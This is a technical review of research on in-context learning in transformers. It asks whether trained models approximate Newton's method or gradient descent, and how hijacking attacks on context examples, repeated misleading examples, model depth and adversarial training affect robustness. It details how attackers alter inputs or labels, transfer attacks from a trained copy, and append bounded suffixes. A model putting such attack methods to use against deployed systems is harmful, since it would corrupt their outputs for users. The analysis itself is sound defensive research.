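Solving least squares requires inverting the matrix S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Iterative Newton starts with a rough guess M for the inverse and repeatedly replaces it with 2M − MSM. For example, if S is the single number 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, which approach the correct inverse, 0.25. The relative error falls from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%, because each step squares it. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor at each step. If that factor were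 0.6, the error would still be 8% after four steps.

To compare the transformer with these methods, Fu, Chen and colleagues froze the trained model and fitted a new output function to each layer to get a prediction from each one. For each layer, they then looked for the number of Newton or gradient steps whose errors best matched the layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three Newton steps. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth. The last few layers essentially computed least squares.

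They also tried inputs that varied 100 times more in some directions than in others, with new directions in every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge on these inputs, while the 12-layer transformer still matched 21 steps of Newton's method. This is good evidence that the transformer doesn't run plain gradient descent, since 12 layers can't carry out 2,000 steps.

The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Fu, Chen and colleagues found a similar match with BFGS, another fast method, and claim only that the model approximates some method of this kind. They prove that a transformer can perform one Newton step per layer, but the trained model is not simply running their construction, because it uses a different attention function and seems to make three steps' worth of progress per layer.

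Linear transformers may also speed up gradient descent. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) describes each layer as performing a complex form of preconditioned gradient descent with something like momentum, which carries part of one step over into the next. Fu, Chen and colleagues note that such variants can reach speeds similar to Newton's method, so the distinction between "gradient descent" and "Newton" is partly one of naming.

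Gradient descent started from zero, iterative Newton and least squares are all linear in the labels, so changing one label can shift their output without limit. A GPT-2-style model's output is bounded, so none of these methods can match it exactly when labels are very large.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, measured how quickly the match breaks down. They trained standard transformers on problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, deeper models improved faster than gradient descent, as Fu, Chen and colleagues had found, but the gains then shrank, and 64 layers were hardly better than 32. The best mean squared error was around 10⁻⁸, almost a million times higher than gradient descent could reach.

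They then made the hidden weights, and therefore all the labels, ten times larger. This would raise the mean squared error of a method with constant relative accuracy by a factor of 100, but the error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of 10⁸. The test scaled every label, whereas a hijacker changes only a few, but it shows that a model can match least squares on ordinary prompts and still fail to match it when the labels are larger.

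Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication, which every candidate method must perform on numbers from the prompt. They prove that a single softmax attention layer can't square its inputs exactly, and in their experiments even eight-layer transformers learned to multiply only approximately. An approximation that works for ordinary values can fail badly on an input or label several times larger.

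The results of Anwar and colleagues are compatible with those of Fu, Chen and colleagues. Fu, Chen and colleagues tested clean prompts from the distributions their models had trained on, where the final layers agree closely with least squares. Anwar and colleagues tested altered prompts, where the agreement weakens as the target moves away from the truth. The attacks show that these models do not compute least squares on every prompt, but the models may still approximate it over a limited range.

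### Do different seeds learn different algorithms?

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether attacks made for one transformer worked on another that differed only in its random seed. Feature attacks on three examples with α = 1 transferred well when the models had three or six layers. Transfer got worse as the models got larger, even though the larger models performed similarly on ordinary prompts. Label attacks on seven examples showed the same pattern.

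Attacks transferred between models of different depths showed the same pattern. Attacks made on small and medium models worked on other small and medium models, while those made on large models worked poorly on models of every other size. This comparison used one randomly chosen source and target for each pair of depths, so it is less reliable than the comparison between seeds.

An attacker without access to the weights can calculate W for the one-layer linear transformer from the training setup alone. For a shallow GPT-2-style model, the attacker could train a copy, design an attack on it, and use that attack on the real model. If the model is deep, such an attack would probably make its answer wrong but not produce the value the attacker chose.

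Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from different seeds. But in their comparison with least squares, the 16-layer model always behaved anomalously, and the 12-layer and two-layer models sometimes did. So some of the failed transfers could instead reflect peculiarities of particular trained models.

A failed transfer is also weak evidence that two models use different algorithms. An attack on three inputs can adjust 60 numbers to produce one output, so many different alterations would work, and the search finds only one. Two models could use the same algorithm on ordinary prompts but make different approximation errors on unusual ones. An alteration tuned to one model's errors would then miss the target on the other. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not mechanistic, meaning it compares outputs without examining the computation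 behind them. They leave open whether the models use different algorithms or different versions of the same one.

Studies of the weights of simpler models have found both agreement and variety in the algorithms those models learn. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They removed unnecessary attention heads, rounded the remaining weights and read off the update that each layer performs. The resulting two-line rule reproduced the models' internal values at every layer they compared, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006 when averaged over ten seeds. When only one label is missing, the rule is GD++, the modified gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found earlier.

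So training can lead to the same algorithm from different starting points, at least in models without softmax and feed-forward layers. The comparison covered only four layers, close to the depth of the small GPT-2-style models whose attacks transferred well.

A much smaller model shows more variety. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, trained a two-layer transformer to fit a straight line to 50 noisy points. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the inputs and labels divided by the variance of the inputs. Linear attention can multiply and add but cannot divide, whereas layer normalization divides by a standard deviation. Hagiwara hand-built a transformer that uses its second layer's normalization for this division, then checked whether trained models do the same.

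In ten training runs with different data and starting weights, all the models became accurate, with mean squared errors between 0.0006 and 0.0027. Only two runs had a correlation above 0.9 between the factor applied by the second normalization and the factor that the slope formula requires. The correlation was 0.51 in the most accurate run and about zero in another.

A follow-up in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) used a mask to keep the query out of the averages that the model computes from the examples. The correlation again exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs. In the most accurate run, the output was almost exactly the sum of the terms in the least-squares formula. Its error was 0.000058, and four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size gave 0.000061, so accuracy on ordinary prompts could hardly distinguish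 the two methods.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a run uses a different algorithm, because the division could take place elsewhere in the network. Hagiwara also shows that different weights can produce identical outputs. The failed attacks on deeper GPT-2-style models show that those models' outputs do differ on altered prompts, regardless of which algorithms they use.

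## Misleading examples with correct labels, and whether depth protects

Li and colleagues study an attacker who uses only correctly labeled examples and gets a wrong answer by choosing which ones the model sees. Anyone who knows the true rule can spot a false label, such as 212 where the rule gives 3, but these examples contain none. Li and colleagues conclude that deeper transformers resist this attack better. Anwar and colleagues, who let the attacker write anything, found no consistent benefit from adding layers.

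### A memorized rule and one repeated example

The task is to classify each input x as 1 or −1. The label is the sign of w*·x, where w* is a hidden vector of length one. The inputs are Gaussian and every prompt has its own w*, as in the regression setup.

Here the hidden vectors scatter around a fixed direction β*, and each lies within 90 degrees of it. A model can memorize β* during training and use it as a first guess. In regression, the hidden vectors averaged to zero, so a model without examples had no basis for a prediction. β* represents the facts a language model learned in training, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

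This guess can be quite accurate. In one set of experiments, Li and colleagues draw each coordinate of w* with mean 1 and variance 0.1, then rescale the vector to length one. A typical w* is about 18 degrees from β*, so β* alone classifies about 90% of ordinary inputs correctly.

A training prompt contains n random examples with correct labels. Earlier formulas called this number N, but from here on N is the number of misleading examples in a test prompt. The test prompt contains no random examples. The attacker finds the boundary point nearest the query, gives it the opposite label and fills the context with N copies of it.

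Suppose w* is (0.6, 0.8) and the query is (1.1, −0.2). Their dot product is 0.5, so the query belongs to class 1 and lies 0.5 from the boundary. Subtracting 0.5w* from the query gives the boundary point (0.8, −0.6). The attacker repeats this point with the label −1.

That label isn't strictly correct, because a point exactly on the boundary belongs to neither class. Moving the point slightly further, to (0.794, −0.608), puts it 0.01 inside class −1 and makes the label true. The label stays true for any smaller distance above zero. Li and colleagues analyze the limit as this distance shrinks to zero. This simplification is harmless because a linear transformer's output is a polynomial in the prompt, so such a tiny shift barely changes it.

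This attack could mislead even an ideal predictor. If the only information available is that a point very close to the query has the label −1, then −1 is usually the best guess for the query too. But an ideal predictor would give the same answer after one copy as after fifty, because the labels contain no noise and a second copy adds no information. In gradient descent on a sum of squared errors, each copy adds another term to the sum, so repeating an example gives it more weight.

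### How the copies overwrite the memory

Li and colleagues treat a trained L-layer model as L gradient steps with the best starting guess and step size.

The best starting point is cβ*, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on L or n. The labels are 1 and −1, but the model's output is linear in the query, and the best linear prediction of such a label is √(2/π) w*·x, or about 0.8 w*·x. Without any examples, β* is the natural replacement for w*, so c is about 0.8. It should be slightly smaller, because the average of unit vectors that point in different directions has length less than one.

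The step size α must balance underfitting against fitting noise. With n random inputs, each step closes about a fraction αn of the distance between the current guess and the least-squares fit to the examples. If the guess moves too little in total, the model stays near its general guess β*, and if it moves too much, the model fits noise, which exists here because no linear function matches the labels exactly. Li and colleagues bound the loss from above by a term of order (1 − αn)^(2L) for the leftover guess and a term of order αdL for the noise. The two balance when α is ln(n/d)/(2nL). Apart from the logarithm, α scales as 1/(nL), so doubling the number of layers halves the step size.

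On the attacker's prompt, every step moves the guess along the same line, because all the inputs are the same vector, x_⊥. This makes it possible to write down the weights exactly. For a query in class 1, the guess after L steps is

w_L = cβ* − (1 − ρ)(1 + m) x_⊥ / ‖x_⊥‖²

with

ρ = (1 − αN‖x_⊥‖²)^L and m = c β*·x_⊥

Here m is the score that memory alone gives to the repeated example. Taking the dot product with the query, which is x_⊥ + σw*, gives

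score = ρm − (1 − ρ) + s, where s = cσ β*·w*

The model answers correctly if the score is positive. As copies accumulate, ρ, which measures how much of the memory remains, falls from 1, and the score for the boundary point moves from the memorized value m to the attacker's −1. The term s doesn't change, because x_⊥ is perpendicular to w* and so the copies carry no information about that direction.

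In the two-dimensional example, let β* be (0.8, 0.6) and c be 0.8. Then m is 0.224 and s is 0.384, so memory alone gives a score of 0.608 and the right answer. The score turns negative once ρ drops below 0.503. With one layer and α = 0.1, each copy lowers ρ by 0.1, and the fifth copy flips the answer. With two layers and α = 0.05, ρ is still 0.56 after five copies, and the sixth flips the answer. With four layers and α = 0.025, it takes seven copies, and adding more layers while shrinking α in proportion never raises this to eight.

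### How much the theorem gives to depth

Li and colleagues prove that depth hardly matters for small attacks. Their Lemma 4.4 shows that if the number of misleading examples, N, is below roughly n/d^(3/2), where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension, the error rate is almost the same as with memory alone. In 20 dimensions, ignoring hidden constants, that means fewer than one misleading example for every 89 training examples.

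Theorem 4.5 covers larger attacks and contains the main claim about depth. It assumes that the query's distance from the boundary follows a uniform distribution, that n is at least of order d² and dL, and that n also exceeds Nd by a large enough factor. The error rate is then at most

c₁ − c₂(1 − a/L)^L

where a is of order Nd/n. The power is simply ρ, with the squared length of the repeated input replaced by its typical size, d. It increases with L, which is why Li and colleagues conclude that deeper models are more robust.

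The increase is small, though. If a is 0.5, the power is 0.50 for one layer, 0.563 for two, 0.586 for four and 0.597 for eight, and it never exceeds e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. The second layer provides more than half of the possible gain.

For smaller a, adding layers gains almost nothing, since the difference between one layer and infinitely many is about a²/2. With a = 0.1, the power rises only from 0.900 with one layer to 0.905 with infinitely many. The theorem requires n to be large compared with Nd, so a is small in the cases it covers. A longer training context helps much more. Doubling n halves a, and reducing a from 0.5 to 0.25 raises a one-layer model's power from 0.50 to 0.75.

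### The step size can reverse the effect

These figures use the same a for every number of layers, so they assume that all models move the same total distance, αL. But the theorem determines αL only up to logarithmic factors, which can easily outweigh a gain of a²/2.

The formula for α can't be exactly right for a single layer. With d = 20 and n = 400, it gives a step of 1.5/n, which overshoots the least-squares fit by half the original distance. A step of about 1/n would reach the fit.

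The best step for each depth is easy to find if the n training inputs cover all directions evenly, which is roughly true when n is at least d². After L steps, a fraction q = (1 − αn)^L of the starting guess remains. The training loss depends on α and L only through q, so the best q is the same at every depth, and the best step is

α = (1 − q^(1/L))/n

For widely scattered tasks with d = 20 and n = 400, the best q is about 0.05. A one-layer model then moves a total of 0.95/n, a two-layer model 1.55/n and an eight-layer model 2.5/n. These models make the same predictions on clean prompts, but the deeper ones end up further toward the wrong label on the attacker's prompt because they move more in total.

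Putting this step into the formula for ρ, with b = Nd/n, gives

ρ = (1 − b + b q^(1/L))^L

The table compares three cases, each with ten copies in 20 dimensions. The last row uses a training length from Li and colleagues' experiments. The best q there is roughly 0.8, because memory is very reliable when tasks are as tightly clustered as those described above.

| Fraction of memory that survives (ρ) | 1 layer | 2 | 4 | 8 | Limit |
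|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total movement fixed at 1/n, n = 400 (a = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Best step, n = 400, q = 0.05 (b = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best step, n = 40, q = 0.8 (b = 5) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

In the middle row, depth makes the model less robust. As a function of b, ρ is a straight line for one layer and the exponential curve q^b for infinitely many layers. Both equal 1 at b = 0 and q at b = 1. The curve lies below the line between these points and above it beyond b = 1, so depth reduces robustness when Nd is less than n and increases it when Nd is greater.

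Theorem 4.5 assumes the first of these conditions. Its bound is still valid, because the hidden logarithmic factors absorb the difference in step size, but it does not imply that deeper models are more robust. This calculation is not a published result. It follows from the closed form that Li and colleagues derive and shares their assumption that every layer takes a step of the same size.

### What else the proof leaves open

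Li and colleagues prove that reordering the steps doesn't change the result, and infer that they can assume equal step sizes without loss of generality. But the result may still depend on the step sizes, so that assumption needs its own justification.

For example, suppose the inputs have total squared sizes of 1 and 3 in two directions. A step of size 1 removes all the error in the first direction, and a step of size 1/3 removes all of it in the second, so taking both steps, in either order, leaves no error. If the two steps must be equal, the best size is 1/2, which leaves a quarter of the error in each direction.

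Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, use this idea to build efficient deep models. They prove that linear attention layers can carry out Chebyshev iteration, a classical method that changes the step size at each step. If the inputs vary κ times more in some directions than in others, it needs a number of layers proportional to √κ, while plain gradient descent with equal steps needs a number proportional to κ.

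Robustness also depends on how the work is divided between layers. In the middle row of the table, two equal steps leave 37% of the memory. If one layer does all the work and the other does nothing, 53% remains, as in a one-layer model. Both arrangements have the same training loss in this idealized setting, so minimizing that loss does not determine how robust a two-layer model will be. When Nd is less than n, equal steps are the least robust division.

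The proof also assumes that training finds the best descent, but the linear transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained matched GD++ rather than plain gradient descent. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (2025), the correspondence between in-context learning and gradient descent depends on the starting guess, which is where the memory enters in this model.

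Theorem 4.5 also compares only upper bounds on error, and a deep model with a smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily have a smaller error. The theorem describes c₁ and c₂ as depending only on the distributions of σ and w*, but in the proof they also include the shares of tasks that fall into different cases, and these shares depend on L. c₁ and c₂ stay constant only if the queries' distances from the boundary are spread widely enough to keep every task in the same case.

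The effect of N depends on how the attention layers combine the examples. Those of Li and colleagues add up the contributions of all examples, whereas the one-layer model of Zhang and colleagues also divides by the number of examples in the prompt. With that division, N identical copies would have the same effect as one, and a single copy would count as much as n copies do in the undivided version. Softmax attention is between the two, because more copies of an example receive more of the total attention, but this total can't exceed one.

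All these theorems are from the February 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Li and colleagues again claim that well-trained deeper transformers are more robust, and again attribute this to finer optimization steps. They now cite "numerical and real-world experiments" as support, whereas in the preprint they cited numerical experiments.

### What the trained models did

The experiments do show a benefit from depth. Li and colleagues first tested gradient descent without a transformer, searching for the best starting point and step size for runs of one to eight steps in 15, 20 and 25 dimensions. The best step size shrank as the number of steps or the training context length increased, as the theory predicts. On the attacker's prompts, with queries 0.1 from the boundary, runs with more and smaller steps classified more queries correctly. This tests the predictions about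 gradient descent but not whether transformers perform it.

They then trained linear transformers of different depths on 20-dimensional problems, with 10, 20, 30 or 40 examples per prompt. On clean prompts, the models were accurate with very few examples and improved with more, so they had memorized β* and learned to adjust it. The deeper models improved faster and ended up more accurate.

On misleading prompts, accuracy fell as the number of copies grew, then leveled off at about 50%. At a given number of copies, deeper models were more accurate, and models trained on longer contexts lost accuracy more slowly. Among GPT-2-style models trained on the same task, deeper ones were also more accurate.

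None of the transformer experiments meets the conditions of Theorem 4.5, which requires n to be at least of order d². Here d² is 400, and the longest training context had 40 examples. Even with that context, Nd exceeds n from the third copy on. In this range, the calculation with the best step sizes favors depth, as in the last row of the table. The experiments therefore fit the idea that smaller steps prevent a model from overreacting to many copies, but they give no evidence about small attacks on models with long training contexts.

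The 50% floor is harder to explain. In the closed form, a one-layer model's score keeps falling as copies are added, so with enough copies the model should choose the wrong class almost every time. The trained models' accuracy instead stops falling at 50%, which is chance level, so they probably don't perform the assumed gradient descent on prompts with many copies.

Li and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply as the distance between the query and the boundary shrank from 0.8 to 0.1, which they attribute to stronger interference from a more similar example. But queries near the boundary are difficult even without an attack. With tasks scattered as in the gradient-descent experiments, a model using memory alone would classify 99% of queries correctly at a distance of 0.8 and only 62% at 0.1. A fair measure of the attack's effect would subtract this drop from the observed one.

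### Depth can also make a model fragile

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares shallow and deep models that extract the same total amount of information from the context. Depth helps only if the information from one layer changes what the next layer extracts. A context of identical copies leaves little for later layers to extract.

Depth can be necessary for accuracy on varied inputs. Kumano relies on having enough layers to implement a robust classifier for Gaussian mixtures, and Gatmiry and colleagues prove a minimum depth for regression. If the inputs vary up to κ times more in some directions than in others, a transformer whose layers perform preconditioned gradient descent needs at least on the order of √κ layers. A transformer with linear attention and unrestricted weights still needs on the order of log κ layers.

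Their proof uses an attack with correct labels. It multiplies all the example inputs and labels in a regression prompt by the same factor, as in the earlier example of doubled inputs, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. For every preconditioned L-layer model, some factor between 1 and 36L² makes its answer wrong by at least a quarter.

The model's output is a polynomial in the scale factor and equals zero when the factor is zero. A polynomial of limited degree can't rise from zero to the correct answer and then stay flat over a long range. Each additional layer raises the degree, so a deeper model can in principle stay accurate over a wider range of scales.

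Training may not produce such a model. Gatmiry and colleagues show that for certain training distributions, a deep linear transformer can reach zero training loss and still make large errors on an almost identical test distribution. They measure the difference between the two distributions by how far the data would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. A distance that shrinks like 9^(−L), where L is the depth, is enough to cause these errors, so the shift that the model is guaranteed to tolerate gets exponentially smaller with depth.

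Looped transformers, which reuse the same weights in every layer, avoid this problem. If the training data include enough prompts with large inputs, a looped model that minimizes the training loss also works on most other distributions over the same range. Among the models Gatmiry and colleagues compare, only the looped ones have a loss that changes monotonically with depth.

Li and colleagues analyze equal-step descent, which corresponds to a looped transformer because every layer does the same thing. But their experiments use ordinary multilayer models, whose layers can each learn a different step. The theory therefore covers looped transformers, which have the better robustness guarantee, but not what can go wrong when each layer has its own weights.

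*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies adversarial changes in the distribution of tasks and finds an advantage for larger models. For linear self-attention, it derives a bound in which the largest tolerable change grows with the square root of the model's capacity. How far this extends to models with many layers is a conjecture, and very deep pretrained models gained less than the conjecture predicts.

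### Why adding layers did not stop hijacking attacks

Anwar and colleagues attacked GPT-2-style regression models of different depths and found no meaningful gain in robustness as the number of layers increased. They set the target at α = 1, the answer to an unrelated task. (This α sets the attacker's target, not the step size.) Their result differs from other work they cite, in which larger networks were more robust to adversarial attacks.

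The architecture doesn't explain the different outcomes. Both groups trained GPT-2-style models with 256 numbers per column, following the setup of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, and both used 20-dimensional inputs. The tasks and attacks differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average task | A direction β* that the model can memorize | Zero |
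| Altered part of the context | All of it | Up to k of 40 examples |
| Content of the altered part | Copies of one true example | Any inputs or labels |
| Attack tailored to each model | No | Yes |
| Measure of failure | Share of queries put in the wrong class | Squared distance from the attacker's target |

The average task may matter most to whether depth protects. In the closed form of Li and colleagues, the copies shift the prediction away from the memorized starting guess, and depth affects only how quickly they override it. If the hidden vectors average to zero, the best starting guess is also zero. Then m and s are both zero and the score is −(1 − ρ), which is negative for every ρ below 1. A single copy is enough to produce the wrong class at any depth, as long as the steps don't overshoot. The regression models of Anwar and colleagues learned tasks of this kind, so they had no memorized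 answer that extra layers could preserve.

Tailoring the attack to the model also removes much of the protection that depth could offer. The copies that Li and colleagues use depend on the query and the true boundary but not on the model, so a two-layer and an eight-layer model receive the same prompt. In the two-dimensional example, the deeper model withstands five copies but fails at seven, so an attacker who could adjust the number of copies would add two more. Anwar and colleagues instead run a new search against every model, with no limit on the size of the altered inputs or labels, so a model that is less sensitive to each change receives larger changes.

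A classifier counts as fully robust until its score crosses zero. In the two-dimensional example with one layer, four copies lower the score from 0.608 to 0.118, which has no effect on accuracy but would increase the error in regression. Depth could therefore improve classification accuracy by slowing a model's drift toward the boundary, even if it does nothing to stop an attacker from setting a numerical output.

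In the bound of Li and colleagues, the damage for a given dimension depends on N/n. This is consistent with the finding of Anwar and colleagues that longer contexts help only if the number of altered examples stays fixed.

To distinguish these explanations, one could train models of several depths on regression tasks that vary around a nonzero mean, then attack each model with repeated true examples and with examples found by a search tailored to that model. If the average task matters more, depth should help against the true examples but stop helping when the mean is set to zero. If tailoring matters more, the search should succeed at every depth, even when the models have reliably learned the average task.

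## What adversarial training on altered contexts changes

Adding layers did not protect GPT-2-style regression models from hijacking. Adversarial training is a more direct remedy. It trains the model on hijacked prompts with the correct answer as the target. This worked well in experiments on GPT-2-style models, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy. The theory covers only a single linear layer, where adversarial training also works, but mostly because the layer stops using its context.

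### Training GPT-2-style models on hijacked prompts

Anwar and colleagues tried two adversarial training schedules on their eight-layer models. Adversarial pretraining uses hijacked prompts from the start, for 500,000 steps. Adversarial fine-tuning trains for 500,000 steps on ordinary prompts, then 100,000 on hijacked ones.

In both schedules, a gradient search against the current model finds new altered examples for each prompt, so the attacks change as the model learns. The search's target is the answer that an unrelated weight vector would give. It alters either one or three of the 40 examples and, to save time, takes only five gradient steps, whereas test attacks take 100.

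Each gradient step of the search needs its own pass through the model, so an adversarial training step takes about six times as much compute as an ordinary one. At that rate, adversarial pretraining takes as much compute as three million ordinary steps, and the fine-tuning schedule as much as 1.1 million. The two schedules gave similar robustness, so someone who already has a trained model can add the protection by fine-tuning it.

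Both schedules made the models much harder to hijack with the type of attack used in training. The gain was largest for feature attacks. Against label attacks, training with three altered examples helped more than training with one.

The protection also extended to attacks the models had not trained on. Models trained with three altered examples resisted attacks on seven, especially if the training used feature or joint attacks. For feature attacks, even training with a single altered example improved robustness to attacks on seven or more. The test attacks also used a search 20 times as long as the training attacks.

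Protection against other types of attack varied more. Training on feature attacks helped a lot against joint attacks, which is unsurprising because 20 of the 21 numbers that a joint attack can change in an example belong to the input. It helped only modestly against label attacks. Training on label attacks also helped only modestly against feature and joint attacks.

Label-attack training moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while the other two kinds of training reduced it very little. A model that always answered zero would also be impossible to hijack, but it would do poorly on clean prompts, so the models trained on feature attacks clearly did not learn to do that.

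### Why accuracy and robustness can coexist in this task

The regression task doesn't force a choice between the two. Suppose an attacker alters k of the 40 examples. The true weight vector w still fits the other 40 − k exactly, because the labels contain no noise. Any vector that fits 40 − k examples must agree with w on at least 40 − 2k of the unaltered ones. If k is at most 10, that is at least 20 random inputs in 20 dimensions, which are enough to determine the vector, so it must be w.

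With up to ten altered examples, a predictor could in principle find w and answer perfectly by searching for a vector that fits enough of the examples. The search is difficult because there are about 18.6 million ways to choose which seven of 40 examples to discard, and an efficient method has to avoid trying them all.

Anwar and colleagues find the success of adversarial training surprising for this reason, and suggest that transformers may be able to solve hard non-convex optimization problems in context. This suggestion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Robust regression is hard when the method must withstand every possible alteration, but here all the alterations come from one search procedure, which starts every altered input or label at zero and doesn't limit how large it can become. A model could do well by discounting examples that look unusual on their own, without working out which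 examples agree with each other.

The test attacks may also be weaker than they look. Kumano notes that many defenses for image classifiers that need little computation seemed to work until somebody tried a stronger attack, although adversarial training has held up better than most. Adversarial training could make the model's output change so irregularly with the altered values that gradient descent gets stuck, even though a successful alteration exists. This would be easy to check for an attack on a single label, because the attacker chooses only one number. One could try a fine grid of values and see whether any produces the target.

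### A bounded attack on one linear layer

In the main theoretical analysis, Fu and colleagues study the one-layer linear transformer under their bounded suffix attack. In this attack, M suffix examples follow N clean examples, and the attacker may move each suffix example's input by up to ε.

The prediction formula is the usual one, averaged over all N + M examples. Moving the input of a suffix example by δᵢ therefore changes the prediction by yᵢ(δᵢ·v)/(N + M), where v is again W x_query. The attacker gets the most from each example by moving its input along v or directly against it, whichever makes the error worse. Together the M examples can shift the prediction by

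ε‖v‖ (sum of |yᵢ| over the suffix) / (N + M)

This shift is proportional to W, so making W smaller reduces it, but also reduces the contributions of the clean examples.

That simple expression holds only when certain blocks of the weights are zero. For general weights, the strongest attack is much harder to calculate, so Fu and colleagues instead analyze training on a surrogate loss, an upper bound on the adversarial loss that has an explicit formula. To derive it, they split the error into a clean part and three parts due to the attack, then bound the square of the sum by a multiple of the sum of the squares.

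They prove that the troublesome blocks stay at zero if they start there, which leaves two terms in the surrogate. One is the ordinary squared error on clean prompts. The other penalizes the size of W, much as in ridge regression. Gradient flow from a small enough starting point converges to

W = (ΓΛ + ε²ψI)⁻¹ Λ

where Λ is the covariance of the inputs and

Γ = ((N + M + 1)/(N + M)) Λ + (tr Λ/(N + M)) I

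ψ = (M/(N + M))² tr Λ

Γ is the matrix whose inverse gives the weights that Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary training, with N + M in place of N. When ε = 0, the new formula reduces to theirs.

Adversarial training therefore adds only the term ε²ψ. This term is the squared product of three factors: the share of the context that the attacker controls, how far each input can move, and the typical size of a label.

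### What happens to the weights

With Λ = I, d = 20, N = 40, M = 10 and ε² = 20, the attacker controls a fifth of the context examples and can move the input in each by about the length of an ordinary input. The matrix Γ is 51/50 + 20/50 = 1.42 times the identity. Since ε and the typical label are both √20, ε²ψ = (0.2 · √20 · √20)² = 16.

Without adversarial training W is 1/1.42, or about 0.70, times the identity. With it, W is 1/17.42, or about 0.06.

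Fu and colleagues define the loss as half the mean squared error. For W = aI and 50 clean examples, it is

10 (1.42a² − 2a + 1)

This gives a loss of about 3.0 for the ordinary model and 8.9 for the adversarially trained one, compared with 10 for always answering zero. When the correct answer is 3, the adversarially trained model answers 0.17 on average. Even an unlimited number of clean examples would leave its loss at 8.9.

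One can also calculate the loss under attack directly from the largest possible shift, without the surrogate. Neither calculation appears in the paper, but both follow from its formulas.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight a | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Loss on 50 clean examples | 3.0 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Typical shift the attacker can cause | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
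| Loss under attack | about 76 | about 12 | 10 |
| Surrogate loss | 329 | 37.7 | 40 |

Adversarial training cuts the loss under attack by more than 80%, but nearly all of this reduction comes from giving the whole context less weight. The model applies the same W to every example and has no positional encoding, so it cannot single out the altered examples or locate the start of the suffix. A model with positional information could ignore the last ten examples and answer from the other 40, with a loss of 3.4 whether or not there was an attack.

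Under attack, the adversarially trained model does slightly worse than always predicting zero, and no choice of W in the prediction formula does better than W = 0. Raising the weight a slightly above zero lowers the clean loss by 20 times the increase in a, but lets the attacker add about 52 times that increase to the loss. With 40 clean examples and this ε, zero is the best weight once the suffix contains four examples.

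The surrogate ranks these two models in the opposite order because it adds the squares of the clean error and the attack separately. A real attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction of its existing error, so even a small push does noticeable damage when that error is large. In the surrogate, a small push adds almost nothing, so the minimum always lies slightly above zero.

The shrinking doesn't prevent the unlimited attack of Theorem 4.1 either. W is not zero, so one altered example can still force any output, though it needs about 12 times as much influence as before.

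### What the bound establishes

Fu and colleagues then ask how a model trained against a suffix of M_train examples copes with a suffix of M_test. Their Theorem 2 bounds its loss under attack by

2 tr[Λ³ (Γ_test Λ + ε²ψ_test I)(Γ_train Λ + ε²ψ_train I)⁻² + Λ]

The subscripts show which suffix length goes into Γ and ψ. The first term depends on both lengths. The last term contributes 2 tr(Λ) for any model, and the first can't be negative, so the bound never falls below 2 tr(Λ).

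That floor is four times the loss of a model that always answers zero. Such a model has a loss of tr(Λ)/2 under any attack on the context, because it doesn't use the context. In the worked case, the floor is 40 and answering zero gives 10. The factor of four comes from bounding the square of a sum of four parts by a multiple of the sum of their squares. Theorem 2 also leaves out the negative term of the surrogate loss, which lowers the loss when predictions point in the right direction.

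The theorem therefore can't show that an adversarially trained model is useful under attack, but it can show that the model is better than an ordinary one. With M_train = M_test = 10, the bound is 42.3, well below the ordinary model's loss of about 76. The theorem also guarantees that the loss stays bounded when the attacker's suffix is somewhat longer than the one used in training.

How fast the guarantee weakens is the paper's main result. Assume that neither suffix is much longer than the clean context, that ε is of order √d and that Λ is bounded. The bound is then at most of order

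d + d²/N + N² (√M_test / M_train)⁴

The lengths appear only in the ratio √M_test / M_train, so if the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffix keeps the last term the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on short suffixes can defend against much longer ones, and experiments on language models support this.

In the linear model, the square root can be explained by how the attacker's shift scales. The shift grows in proportion to M_test when the suffix is short compared with the clean context. Once the attack penalty dominates the formula for W, the weight shrinks in proportion to 1/M_train². The shift is therefore proportional to M_test/M_train², the square of the ratio in the bound.

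In the worked case with M_train = 10, lengthening the attacker's suffix from 10 to 40 examples raises the part of the bound above the floor from 2.3 to 13.3. Training with a suffix of 20 examples lowers it to 1.9. But the weight also drops from 0.057 to 0.022, and the loss on 60 clean examples is 9.6. A short training suffix is enough to defend against a long attack here because even a short one removes most of the context's influence on the model's predictions.

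Adversarial training may work differently in larger models. The square-root relation could hold in a language model for some other reason, but the proof wouldn't explain why, since it applies to a model whose only defense is a smaller W. Anwar and colleagues' models kept nearly all their accuracy after training on feature attacks, so they must have learned something different.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of examples

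In continuous adversarial training, a language model is trained on altered embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Finding harmful changes to embeddings is much faster than finding harmful words, because embeddings vary continuously and gradient descent can work on them directly. The training also protects against harmful prompts made of real words, even though the altered embeddings may not correspond to any real word.

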